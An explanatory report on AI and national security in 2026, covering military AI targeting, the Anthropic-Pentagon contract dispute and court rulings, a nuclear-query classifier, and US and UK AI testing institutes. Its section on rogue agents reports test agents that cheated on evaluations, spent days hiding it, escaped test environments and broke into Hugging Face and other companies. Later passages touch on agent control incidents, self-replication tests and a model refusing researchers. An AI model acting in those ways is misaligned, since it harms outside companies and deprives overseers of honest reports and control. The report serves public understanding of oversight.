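A Ukrainian drone developer interviewed for *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) called the problem a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. The danger may spread, because NATO acquired its own version of Maven in 2025, according to *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (Chatham House, 2026).

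### Agents that attacked real systems

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents whose hacking skills they were testing had escaped the test environments and broken into other companies' systems, according to Reuters' *US House Democrats seek answers from OpenAI, Anthropic over rogue AI agents*. Anthropic's agents entered three companies' systems. Meta later reported a breach too, according to Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face hack by rogue AI agents*.

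The most detailed public testimony concerns OpenAI's agents, which broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Chris Painter, president of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, testified to senators on 30 September (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). He said OpenAI had started about 10,000 agents, of which roughly 1,200 joined a shared message board and about 700 took part in the attack. The agents had found ways to cheat on their tests and spent days trying to hide it.

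About 7 per cent of the agents therefore joined in. But this figure is weak evidence of how likely another attack is, because agents that exchange messages are not independent trials. One agent's idea can reach hundreds of others within hours. The 10,000 agents may count as a single trial for estimating how often a whole group will break out.

### A breach, a failed test or lost control?

Some witnesses and officials treated the incidents mainly as breaches of cyber security. Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, which protects industrial systems, told the senators that AI wasn't necessarily inventing new attacks but was "compressing time and lowering the barrier to entry". He gave the example of an attacker who used AI against a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, but failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. He said many small American utilities lack the staff and money to monitor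 their networks. Senator Chris Van Hollen asked OpenAI to give federal cyber security agencies the information they need to assess its models, according to Scripps News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*.

Others focused on the testing. In August, 29 House Democrats asked OpenAI how it monitored agents, citing a Reuters report that monitoring had been disconnected during some earlier tests. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, called the company "reckless" for continuing to test after it had detected rogue behaviour. If he is right, OpenAI's staff had the warning they needed, and the company's failure was to keep testing. OpenAI called the incident a warning about increasingly capable AI and said it had published a detailed report and was strengthening its security and alignment practices.

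Safety evaluators saw the incidents as closer to a loss of control. Painter described the break-in as an offshoot of the agents' "much more ambitious goal". Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation company Apollo Research, called the incidents "warning shots". He wanted independent tests throughout a model's development and for people to remain able to read its reasoning. A senator asked him how soon AI systems would communicate in ways that humans couldn't clearly interpret. Hobbhahn answered "Minus 12 months", because researchers had already seen this in an OpenAI model the year before.

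Each of these descriptions fits part of what happened. The agents broke into real systems, which was a breach, and the test failed as a test because it harmed an outside company. Whether this was a loss of control is harder to judge, because the escapes were temporary. Reiner and Shanahan write that experts can't agree on whether a loss of control would be visible before it mattered. These agents tried to conceal what they were doing, which strengthens the pessimists' argument that it would not be.

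The label affects who has to act and how. A breach calls for better defences, a failed test calls for stricter isolation and monitoring, and a loss of control may call for a halt to development. Gaudette's advice applies under any of these labels, because changing default passwords makes a utility harder for both a criminal and a runaway agent to attack.

Lawyers asked who should pay, a question neither the engineers nor the evaluators had answered. Hugging Face had never agreed to bear the risks of OpenAI's tests. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told the hearing that criminal law usually depends on proving human intent, which is difficult when an agent acts by itself. He suggested strict liability where agents kill or injure someone or damage critical infrastructure, so that a company would pay whether or not it was careless. In *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue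 AI Agents*, published by the civil-liberties group the Brennan Center, Toh (2026) wanted Congress to examine systemic failures with regulation in mind.

### Secrecy and missing totals

Both kinds of evidence come from organisations that control what others can see. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays a CNN report that the Pentagon had not released the results of its inquiry months after starting it. Hawley complained that OpenAI had "redacted many important details". Senator Andy Kim told the hearing that companies may never report many of the incidents. A company that discloses a breach may look more dangerous than a competitor that has had several without disclosing them.

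The missing totals are as serious a problem. One breakout would mean a rate of 2 per cent if developers had run 50 tests as large as OpenAI's, but 0.02 per cent if they had run 5,000. The Minab school was one of more than 1,000 targets that American forces struck in the first 24 hours. If it was the only mistake, the error rate was below 0.1 per cent. The strike on the school almost certainly came to light because so many children died. A mistaken strike on a single house might never be counted, and neither would a strike that staff cancelled because AI had found a family inside.

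These cases can show that a kind of failure is possible and how it happened, but not whether AI targeting kills more civilians than the methods it replaced, or how often agents under test will escape.

### Did anyone's priorities change?

There is little public sign that Gaza or Minab made armed forces less eager to use AI for targeting. In April, within about two months of the school strike, the Pentagon revised its targeting guidance to give AI a larger role. Palantir responded to Minab by building more software, which rechecks old intelligence for inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. That could prevent another such strike, but staff who already expected Maven to find outdated records might now rely on it even more.

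The agent incidents had a clearer effect on what politicians said. House Democrats told Anthropic that the breaches could have serious implications for national security, applying the security community's language to one of the safety community's main fears. Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a regulator had set safety rules. More than 1,100 technology employees, along with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed a letter urging the government to support international work on ways to manage the pace of AI. The Trump administration had said very little in public about the incidents by early August, when the president complained that members of Congress wanted to regulate the industry "out of business".

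At the September hearing, senators again raised competition with China. Senator Joni Ernst wanted stronger safeguards but warned that China wouldn't pause if the United States did. Senator Gary Peters also feared a competitive disadvantage. Senator Ruben Gallego asked why a government that severely restricts the internet would let rogue agents "go crazy" in its own economy. If he is right to doubt this, China has its own reasons to restrain such agents, and the United States could expect some restraint without having to trust the Chinese government.

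## Two disputes over military use of commercial AI

American planners were using Anthropic's Claude inside the Maven system when the war with Iran began on 28 February 2026, one day after President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude. Anthropic had refused to let the military use the model for every lawful purpose. Eight years earlier, Google employees had objected to their company's work on an early version of Maven.

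Both disputes are well documented because Google's employees talked to reporters and a court released Anthropic's emails. But they are only two cases, both American, and companies and armed forces may settle many similar disagreements in private.

### Google and Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than analysts could watch. The software was trained on labelled footage to find and classify objects such as vehicles and people, so analysts could concentrate on the parts worth watching. Google helped with the image recognition and said its technology only flagged images for people to review and was for "non-offensive uses".

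In the spring of 2018, more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter that said "Google should not be in the business of war". They asked the company to cancel the contract and promise never to build warfare technology. They also argued that Google couldn't pass moral responsibility for its products on to its customers. About a dozen employees resigned. Lucy Suchman, who later wrote about Israel's Gospel system, helped write a letter of support from academics. They feared that software that finds objects for an analyst would later find targets for a weapon.

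Even perfect accuracy would not have removed the employees' main objection to the software, and it might have troubled them more by making the software more useful in war. Robert Work, who had set up the project as deputy defence secretary, complained that the employees ignored the lives it might save. He also asked why a company that wouldn't help the Pentagon had opened an AI research centre in China.

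In June 2018 Google told its staff that it wouldn't renew the contract. Days later it published AI principles in which it promised not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. It said it would still work with the military on other things, such as cyber security and training.

The Pentagon found other contractors, including Palantir, and the project grew into the Maven Smart System. The Pentagon also asked an advisory board chaired by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, to draft ethical principles for military AI, and adopted them in 2020. So the protest may have had some influence on policy.

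Google dropped its pledge on weapons and surveillance in February 2025, less than seven years after making it. Employees had changed the company's policy, but no law or contract required Google to keep it. Google's AI leaders cited global competition and said that democracies should lead in AI. By December 2025, the Pentagon was offering its staff a version of Google's Gemini on a new platform, GenAI.mil (Albergotti, 2026, *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth jabs Anthropic over safety policies*).

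### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic, unlike the protesters at Google, wanted to work with the military. Intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin sets out these facts as undisputed in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

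The military's terms of use allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". Both limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see what the military asked Claude, and it couldn't alter or shut down a model once the military had installed it.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses", a demand that Secretary of War Pete Hegseth extended to other AI contracts in his January strategy. Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept those two.

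Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued the point by email for three months with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei wrote that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. On surveillance, he wrote that AI had made things possible that "existing law was not written to address". He said his proposals came from knowing how the models fail, and he wasn't second-guessing how the military runs its operations. He also offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

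An attempt by Anthropic to be flexible seems to have backfired. According to Michael, the company's leaders said in December that they might allow exceptions to the limits if the Pentagon called them in real time. Anthropic may have thought it was offering a compromise, but an officer facing incoming missiles can't wait to reach a supplier by phone. Michael later wrote in a memo that the company wanted "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Lin found no evidence that it had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy.

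### The supply-chain-risk label

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government didn't dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". But he gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs for national defence.

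One of these threats implied that Anthropic's product was dangerous to national security and the other that it was essential to it, but both make sense as ways to pressure a supplier.

Amodei refused. On the 27th Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance and betrayal" and announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. The government's whole written case for the label is in Michael's four-page memo, dated 2 March, three days after Hegseth's announcement. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and said "I think we are very close here".

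The government remained inconsistent. The military kept using Claude during the war with Iran, and other agencies talked to Anthropic about Mythos, a new model good at finding security flaws in software. Michael said in September that the Pentagon had moved about 90 per cent of its classified AI work to other suppliers, according to Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher’s AI Warning* (2026).

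### What other companies accepted

Elon Musk's company xAI had already agreed to all lawful uses on classified networks. OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of Hegseth's order. It accepted "all lawful purposes", but the wording it published also said its AI wouldn't independently direct autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy required human control. After the public and OpenAI's own staff criticized the agreement, OpenAI and the Pentagon added a clause against deliberate surveillance of Americans. OpenAI also kept control of its safety filters.

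Amodei told his employees that the safeguards OpenAI had described were "safety theater". His complaint had some basis, because a limit tied to Pentagon policy changes when the policy does. For example, if a new secretary dropped a requirement that a human approve a certain kind of strike, the military could immediately use OpenAI's model for such strikes without that approval. Under Anthropic's terms, it would need the company's consent. The Pentagon objected to this consent requirement, which Anthropic saw as the purpose of its limits.

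Google reportedly agreed in April to allow its AI to be used for "any lawful government purpose" in classified work. The agreement said that the AI wasn't meant for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gave Google no veto over lawful operations. More than 600 employees had asked the company to refuse classified work, but this time it signed.

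Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned over its agreement. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, a competitor. But the staff protests had less effect than those in 2018, when a few thousand signatures were enough to end a contract.

One company's refusal also has little effect when the customer has alternatives. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had "many other vendors to choose from". If four suppliers each independently had an even chance of refusing a term, the chance of all four refusing would be 0.5⁴, or about 6 per cent.

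| | Google, 2018 | Anthropic, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Who objected | Employees | The company's leaders |
| What they objected to | Any work on warfare technology | Two uses |
| What the Pentagon did | Found other contractors | Found other contractors and labelled the company a risk |
| What became of the limit | Google adopted a pledge, then dropped it in 2025 | Anthropic kept its limits and lost the work |

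### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had issued the label under two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August, Judge Lin ruled that the government had illegally punished the company for its public criticism. One of the laws defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and she found no evidence that Anthropic would do so. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier but had gone much further.

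The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation in September by two votes to one. The law behind it covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product, and the majority decided that this didn't require bad intentions. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority thought it reasonable to worry that people might die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought this law required malice too.

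The courts drew different conclusions from much the same facts. The majority cited Claude's refusal to answer questions from researchers at one agency. Lin had discussed what appears to be the same episode at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, noting that the agency was using the ordinary commercial version and that Anthropic had fixed the problem. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) reports that the majority also pointed out that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. Lin had found that nobody can update a Claude model in that way, and that the Pentagon tests each new model before using it.

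The law firm worries about how far the appeals court's reasoning extends, and asks whether a haulage company that refused to send drivers into a war zone without protection would become a supply chain risk. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* notes that the court treated how Anthropic trains Claude as a possible constraint on operations. The same reasoning could apply to most leading developers, because they train their models to refuse some requests.

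In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. On 20 November, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed similar rulings three times since 2018. Michael said on television that day that the company was "definitely" still a supply chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The label that the appeals court upheld remained in force.

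### The best case for each side

Anthropic's best argument is that it has studied how its models fail. An officer who wrongly assumes that Claude can choose targets alone may not discover the mistake until somebody has died. In his public statement before the deadline, Amodei wrote that autonomous weapons might prove important for national defence, but that today's models weren't reliable enough to control them.

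He made a different argument about surveillance, which was that American agencies can legally buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant. A few analysts could never have read such records for a whole country, but a model could combine them into a profile of almost anyone. The law rests on the assumption that the government can't examine that many records, which is no longer true, so "all lawful uses" would allow surveillance that legislators may never have considered.

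The Pentagon's strong reply is that voters can remove a president but not Amodei. Military decisions involve allies, secret intelligence and the lives of soldiers, about which an AI company knows little. If every supplier added its own conditions, officers might need legal advice to know which software they could use in an operation. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, argues that a supplier the military depends on creates uncertainty in operations if it keeps control over lawful uses. A rule against suppliers restricting lawful uses would also protect the country from a supplier with worse values than Anthropic's.

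But Congress is also elected and can set limits, and it was considering several, including Senator Slotkin's bill. Until it passes one, the executive's own lawyers mostly decide what counts as "lawful", sometimes in secret. The argument from democracy also supports the Pentagon's right to buy from another company much better than it supports banning contractors from doing unrelated business with this one.

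Anthropic's position also has a weakness, because a company that can't see how its model is used can't tell whether the customer is keeping to the limits. Those limits would have worked mainly by making military lawyers hesitate.

### Was it about risk, or about who decides?

Amodei and Michael exchanged contract language. If the dispute had been only about reliability, the two sides could instead have agreed on a test and a pass mark for a particular weapon. The government and Anthropic had already worked together on testing for nuclear risks.

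Anthropic and the government even agreed about part of the risk. Michael's memo called AI models "acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and warned that their behaviour could drift. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Judge Gregory Katsas, who later wrote the majority's opinion, said at the May hearing that the government would still have "this concern that the model is still unpredictable". Safety researchers have said for years that language models are unpredictable. Anthropic concluded that the military shouldn't let such a model kill people by itself, while the government concluded that it shouldn't trust Anthropic. But unpredictability can't explain why the Pentagon replaced Claude with other companies' models, which are unpredictable too.

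Anthropic and the Pentagon may have been thinking of different failures. Anthropic worried about a model that attacks the wrong people, and the Pentagon worried about one that refuses a lawful order. Training a model to refuse more often might reduce the first danger but increase the second, so safety researchers and officers could disagree about what counts as a reliable model even with the same test results.

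Ethical objections explain more of the Google dispute than of the Anthropic one. Anthropic was willing to sell most of what the protesters at Google objected to. Its limit on surveillance was closer to the protesters' position, because a more accurate surveillance system would threaten privacy more, so no engineering test could have settled that part of the argument.

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon was more about who had the authority to set limits on military use than about anything else. If the Pentagon's public assurances about surveillance and autonomous weapons are true, Anthropic's limits would have blocked nothing the Pentagon planned to do. The Pentagon also accepted somewhat similar language from OpenAI, as long as the law and the Pentagon's own policy set the limits. In *Anthropic – Pentagon emails reveal the real fight*, Constantin (2026) also reads the emails as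 a fight over who decides how the military uses frontier AI.

The two questions are partly connected, though. Someone who thinks that models fail in ways only their makers understand has a reason to give the makers a say, while someone who sees AI as like other military equipment will see no more reason to consult Anthropic about a target than the manufacturer of a jet.

Bargaining made the dispute worse. Hegseth had threatened the company publicly, so accepting its terms would have looked like a defeat. Anthropic had told its staff and customers that it stood for safety, and said that dropping the limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". That may have been sincere, but it also made giving in harder. Hegseth and Michael had been more conciliatory in private. Hegseth found the company's concerns understandable, and Michael thought a deal was close. The two sides'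 public positions are therefore a poor guide to how far apart they were on the risks.

The court papers also show that Anthropic had support from the national security community, which contradicts the idea that this was a fight between AI safety and national security. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists former service secretaries, former national security officials, civil liberties groups and Catholic ethicists among those who filed briefs for Anthropic in Washington. Leon Panetta, a former defence secretary and CIA director, filed a joint brief for Anthropic with IST, which began its survey of security practitioners eight days later. The case record lists one brief for the Pentagon, from Thayer. Serving officials couldn't easily have filed a brief against their own department, however, and some of Anthropic's supporters may have cared more about free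 speech or government overreach than about its limits on AI.

### The "doom loop"

Michael seems to disagree with many safety researchers about at least one risk. In September Jacob Coxon, an engineer who had just left Anthropic, wrote that people inside the industry believed AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". His posts drew more than 150 million views. Claims Journal reports that Michael told a defence conference it was easy to get caught up in a "doom loop", and attributed the reaction to "fear of change". He thought the free market, cooperation within the industry and engagement with the government could reduce the dangers.

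Coxon's forecast is extreme, and a viral post is weak evidence for it. But Michael's answer addressed why people were frightened, not whether they were right. He answered less than two months after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had broken into other companies' systems. If officials in his position assume that such warnings only reflect fear of change, safety researchers will find it hard to get them to listen to more modest ones.

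This disagreement came six months after the contract talks failed, and the contract had little to do with extinction. Albergotti quotes the safety advocate Nate Soares as saying that a superintelligence that wanted to wipe out humanity wouldn't need conventional weapons. Anthropic's two conditions were closer to the AI ethics community's concerns. Someone who shared Coxon's fear would want limits on how companies train their most powerful models, and the Pentagon could have accepted both conditions without slowing that training.

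## Government institutes and joint testing

Almost two years before its contract talks with the Pentagon failed, Anthropic began letting another part of the American government try to get nuclear secrets out of Claude. That work produced a safeguard that the company deployed. Other government attempts to connect AI developers with security officials have produced less. The main American testing centre has changed its name twice since 2025 and lost two directors in 2026.

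### What neither side can judge alone

Suppose a tester at an AI company asks a model about nuclear weapons and gets a confident, detailed answer. The tester can't tell whether the answer is dangerous or nonsense, because the information needed to check it is classified. A government physicist with the right clearance could tell, but might not know how to get the model's best answer. If the physicist asked once and the model refused, the government might conclude that the model was safe, even though a different prompt would have gotten an answer.

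In biology, much more of the science is public, so a company can hire experts to check a model's answers. Governments still know things the company doesn't, such as which groups have tried to make weapons and what stopped them. That knowledge matters because a model adds much more risk if it helps hostile groups past the step where they usually fail than if it repeats a published method they already have.

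Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, give a broader reason for working together. Their paper, *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, compares the cost of looking for a scientific breakthrough with and without AI. A team of six experts might cost about $1 million for each promising idea. AI agents might generate and test a thousand ideas for a few hundred dollars, or well under a dollar each. At those prices, AI could be better value even if each attempt were a million times less likely to succeed.

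The figures are rough, and the argument only works where a solution is easy to check, as in some code-breaking problems. But if it holds, officials can't rely on their own scientists' sense of what is feasible to estimate what a rival might discover. Generous and colleagues conclude that the United States has to try the same searches itself, on a large scale and with the best commercial models. Such a programme could create the very knowledge it was meant to warn about. A rival that heard of it might also mistake it for a weapons programme, the kind of misreading Jervis described.

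The three authors also share one of the safety community's main fears, an AI outside human control. They treat it as a threat on the scale of a hostile state, and point out that deterrence might not work on something that doesn't fear retaliation. They want an isolated computer for studying such systems, and teams ready to respond if one escapes. They admit that the national laboratories haven't been effective so far in warning about what AI could do to the country's defences.

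### Claude and the nuclear agency

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Department of Energy, looks after the American nuclear arsenal and works to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Its experts began testing Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024 and later tested a newer version, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). They worked in a top secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a frontier model.

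After a year of this, Anthropic and the NNSA started to build a defence. According to Anthropic, the NNSA drew up a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list at a classification level that allowed it to be shared with the company. Anthropic's staff used it to build a classifier, a program that labels conversations much as a spam filter labels emails.

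The NNSA couldn't reveal its secrets and Anthropic didn't want to hand over its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on invented conversations. The NNSA supplied examples, Anthropic generated hundreds more from them, and the agency checked whether the classifier had labelled them correctly. Anthropic then made corrections and repeated the process. The company wrote that bridging the gap between the two organisations had been harder than the technical work.

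In a preliminary test, the classifier caught 94.8 per cent of queries about nuclear weapons and didn't flag any harmless ones. It labelled 96.2 per cent of conversations correctly.

All the errors were missed weapons queries. They made up 3.8 per cent of all labels and 5.2 per cent of the weapons queries, so weapons queries were about 73 per cent of the test (3.8 ÷ 5.2). FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports more than 300 invented prompts. If the test used about 300, only about 80 were harmless. Finding no false alarms among 80 conversations shows only that the false-alarm rate is probably below about 4 per cent, by the rule of dividing 3 by the number of trials.

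Even a much lower false-alarm rate could matter in real use, where very few people ask how to build a bomb. Suppose a million conversations touch on nuclear subjects and 100 of them are dangerous. The classifier would catch about 95 of those. If it flagged 1 per cent of the rest, it would produce about 10,000 false alarms, and fewer than one flag in 100 would be genuine. Anthropic found false alarms when news from the Middle East led more people to discuss nuclear weapons. A second program, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly classified these as harmless.

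The 94.8 per cent also applies only to prompts like those in the test, and people who want a weapon will look for others. When Anthropic published its results, it was running the classifier on only part of Claude's traffic and didn't say how much. Encouragingly, the classifier caught the deliberately alarming prompts that Anthropic's own red team sent Claude without knowing it was running.

It is unclear how much of the partnership survived President Trump's February 2026 order that agencies stop using Anthropic's products. The company had planned to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could work with the NNSA in the same way.

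This project had an advantage that the later contract talks lacked. Anthropic and the NNSA both wanted to stop strangers from getting help with a nuclear weapon, so they only had to agree on how to recognise an attempt. They could also divide the work without the agency giving up its secrets or the company giving up control of its model. To build a classifier for mass surveillance, they would first have had to agree on what counted as wrong.

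### A taskforce and a committee

In November 2024, the US AI Safety Institute, then a year old, set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce to do this kind of work across the government. Its first members came from the Pentagon, including the National Security Agency (NSA); the Department of Energy and ten of its laboratories; the Department of Homeland Security; and the National Institutes of Health. The institute chaired the taskforce and knew how to test models, while the members brought expertise in nuclear, biological, chemical and cyber threats.

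TRAINS included the agencies that would deal with a pathogen or an attack on the power grid, but none that enforces civil rights law, which shows what its founders meant by risk. It isn't clear whether TRAINS is still active. In June 2026, President Trump gave part of a similar job to another group, made up of the NSA, the Treasury and CISA, which protects civilian networks.

The Pentagon's AI Futures Steering Committee looks further ahead. The defence authorisation act for 2026 required the Pentagon to set it up by 1 April, with the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in charge. It is meant to forecast where AI is heading, including towards artificial general intelligence, and work out how the military should evaluate, adopt and control systems more advanced than today's. A report to Congress is due by the end of January 2027. It is also unclear how far the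 committee has got.

On paper, the committee is unusual because the same senior officials must consider both adoption and loss of control. But they work for a department that rewards speed, and the report to Congress should show whether they asked for anything that would slow the department's AI projects.

### What the new names left out

Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes in November 2023. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, then changed the name again in 2026 to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after Trump decided that "super intelligence" was a better name for AI. Only the British institute put "security" in its title, but the American centre also turned towards security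 work. When the Commerce Secretary announced the CAISI name, he told the centre to concentrate on "demonstrable" risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

As a strategy, this made good sense. Many Republicans had come to associate "safety" with censorship, whereas few politicians of any party oppose security. Studying how criminals and hostile states might use AI also gives an institute and the intelligence services a reason to talk to each other.

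In *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), written in the week of the British change, the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, objected that the new remit covered only harms with a clear perpetrator, such as fraud, cyberattacks and child sexual abuse. The remit explicitly excluded bias and freedom of speech. The group was more worried about ordinary malfunction, for example in an AI that helps run an electricity grid. It compared the new approach to ignoring the safety of an aeroplane and worrying only about who the pilot is.

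In practice, the British institute continued to work on malfunction. In April 2025, two months after its name changed, it published RepliBench, a set of tests of whether a model could copy itself to other computers and keep running. In July it launched the Alignment Project, a fund for research on keeping AI systems to their intended goals. Both problems can arise without a hostile state or criminal. The institute has also continued to study how well AI can change people's political opinions.

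The British government said its institute would not work on bias. In March 2025, Wired reported that the American institute had sent its outside research partners a new agreement that left out AI safety, responsible AI and fairness, and asked them to reduce "ideological bias" in models instead. A researcher studying bias in the earlier sense, such as whether a model rejects more job applicants from one ethnic group, could no longer expect much help from either institute.

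In October 2026, the American centre returned to loss of control under another name, publishing guidance with the NSA and CISA for organisations that train or test AI agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant action that nobody instructed and that breaks its operator's rules or escapes human oversight. If a hacker tricks the agent into doing the same thing, the agencies count the action as instructed, so it isn't a control incident. This is close to the old engineering distinction between safety and security, and the NSA has now co-published guidance on the safety side.

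The advice would have been useful before the breakouts of July 2026. For example, developers should assume that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in the restrictions placed on them, be able to shut the agents down quickly, and record near misses.

But an agent that follows instructions to track protesters wouldn't cause a control incident, however much harm it did. The institutes' name changes therefore hurt the safety community less than it had feared. The ethics community lost more, because discrimination was the subject officials were most willing to drop.

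It is harder to show that the new names helped the institutes. The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* puts the American centre's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. The British institute was already well funded, since the government had given £100 million in 2023 to the taskforce it grew out of. Nobody can know whether the American centre would have closed if it had kept "safety" in its name.

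### The American centre in 2026

Since then, the American centre has received official attention but has not been very stable. The Associated Press reports that in April 2026 its new director lost the job within days of being hired, and that the next one resigned after a few months. The head of its parent institute was still acting director in November. The centre had also stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems behave, and in August members of Congress began asking why. OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

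The centre is part of the Commerce Department, but the White House has been informally taking it over. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. A White House official attributed the move to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. Two former officials described similar reporting lines to the Associated Press.

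Critics fear that the White House might alter or bury findings that embarrass AI companies. Others see a chance for the centre to get more influence and perhaps more money. Both could be right, because staff who work close to the president's advisers can warn them quickly about a dangerous model but are also easier to talk out of doing so. One safeguard would be to publish the test results, as the government does for car crash tests, but the centre has stopped doing that.

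The centre also has to update its methods to test agents. Sayash Kapoor, who studies AI evaluations, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. Older tests check only whether the booking is correct, so they would miss a serious mistake along the way. Someone has to read through every step, which takes much longer. The centre's budget is $10 million, compared with the $55 billion that the Pentagon wants for autonomous warfare.

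### Clayton's task force

On 4 October 2026, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. The Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the force's other leaders as the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the head of the government's personnel office and Emil Michael, who had negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon. The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff. Clayton is a lawyer and former financial regulator with no background in the technology industry, according to AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026).

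Clayton said that "the risk of not being first is high" and that being first would make it easier to deal with AI's dangers. Aschenbrenner made the same safety argument for racing, and Rendall and colleagues doubted it.

However, Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* says the task force must report within 120 days, around the end of January 2027, on AI's dangers and benefits and what the government should do about them. It will also review how the government learns about breaches and other incidents. Trump said it would consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations as well as companies. This gives the ethics community a chance to be heard, but no place on the task force. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center told the Associated Press that appointing Clayton and Michael shows the administration treating model safety as a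 matter for secret executive decisions, which overshadows privacy and civil rights.

The Justice Department has set up its own task force to work with Clayton's, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. The new task force will pursue foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters who misuse AI. Prosecutors need a perpetrator, so it is much better suited to adversarial misuse than to an agent that breaks out of a test by itself. However, one of its leaders also spoke of pressing companies to keep safeguards on how their systems behave.

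The task force's first visible work has been with companies that signed a voluntary accord in September to police themselves. At a meeting on 3 December, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX and Anthropic each agreed to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by the end of the year to monitor the safety of their models, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They also agreed to a 31 January deadline for minimum standards for internal controls. These controls are supposed to monitor the models' "alignment", so that the models don't get into computer systems in unexpected ways.

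A year earlier, few people would have expected an intelligence chief's task force to ask companies about alignment. Anthropic also attended, although the Pentagon still considers it a supply chain risk. But the companies choose and pay the auditors, and the government hasn't explained what happens to a company that misses a deadline. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group that works on technology, asked the Associated Press what role is left for government testers if the largest companies evaluate themselves or hire someone else to do it.

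### The one-way mirror

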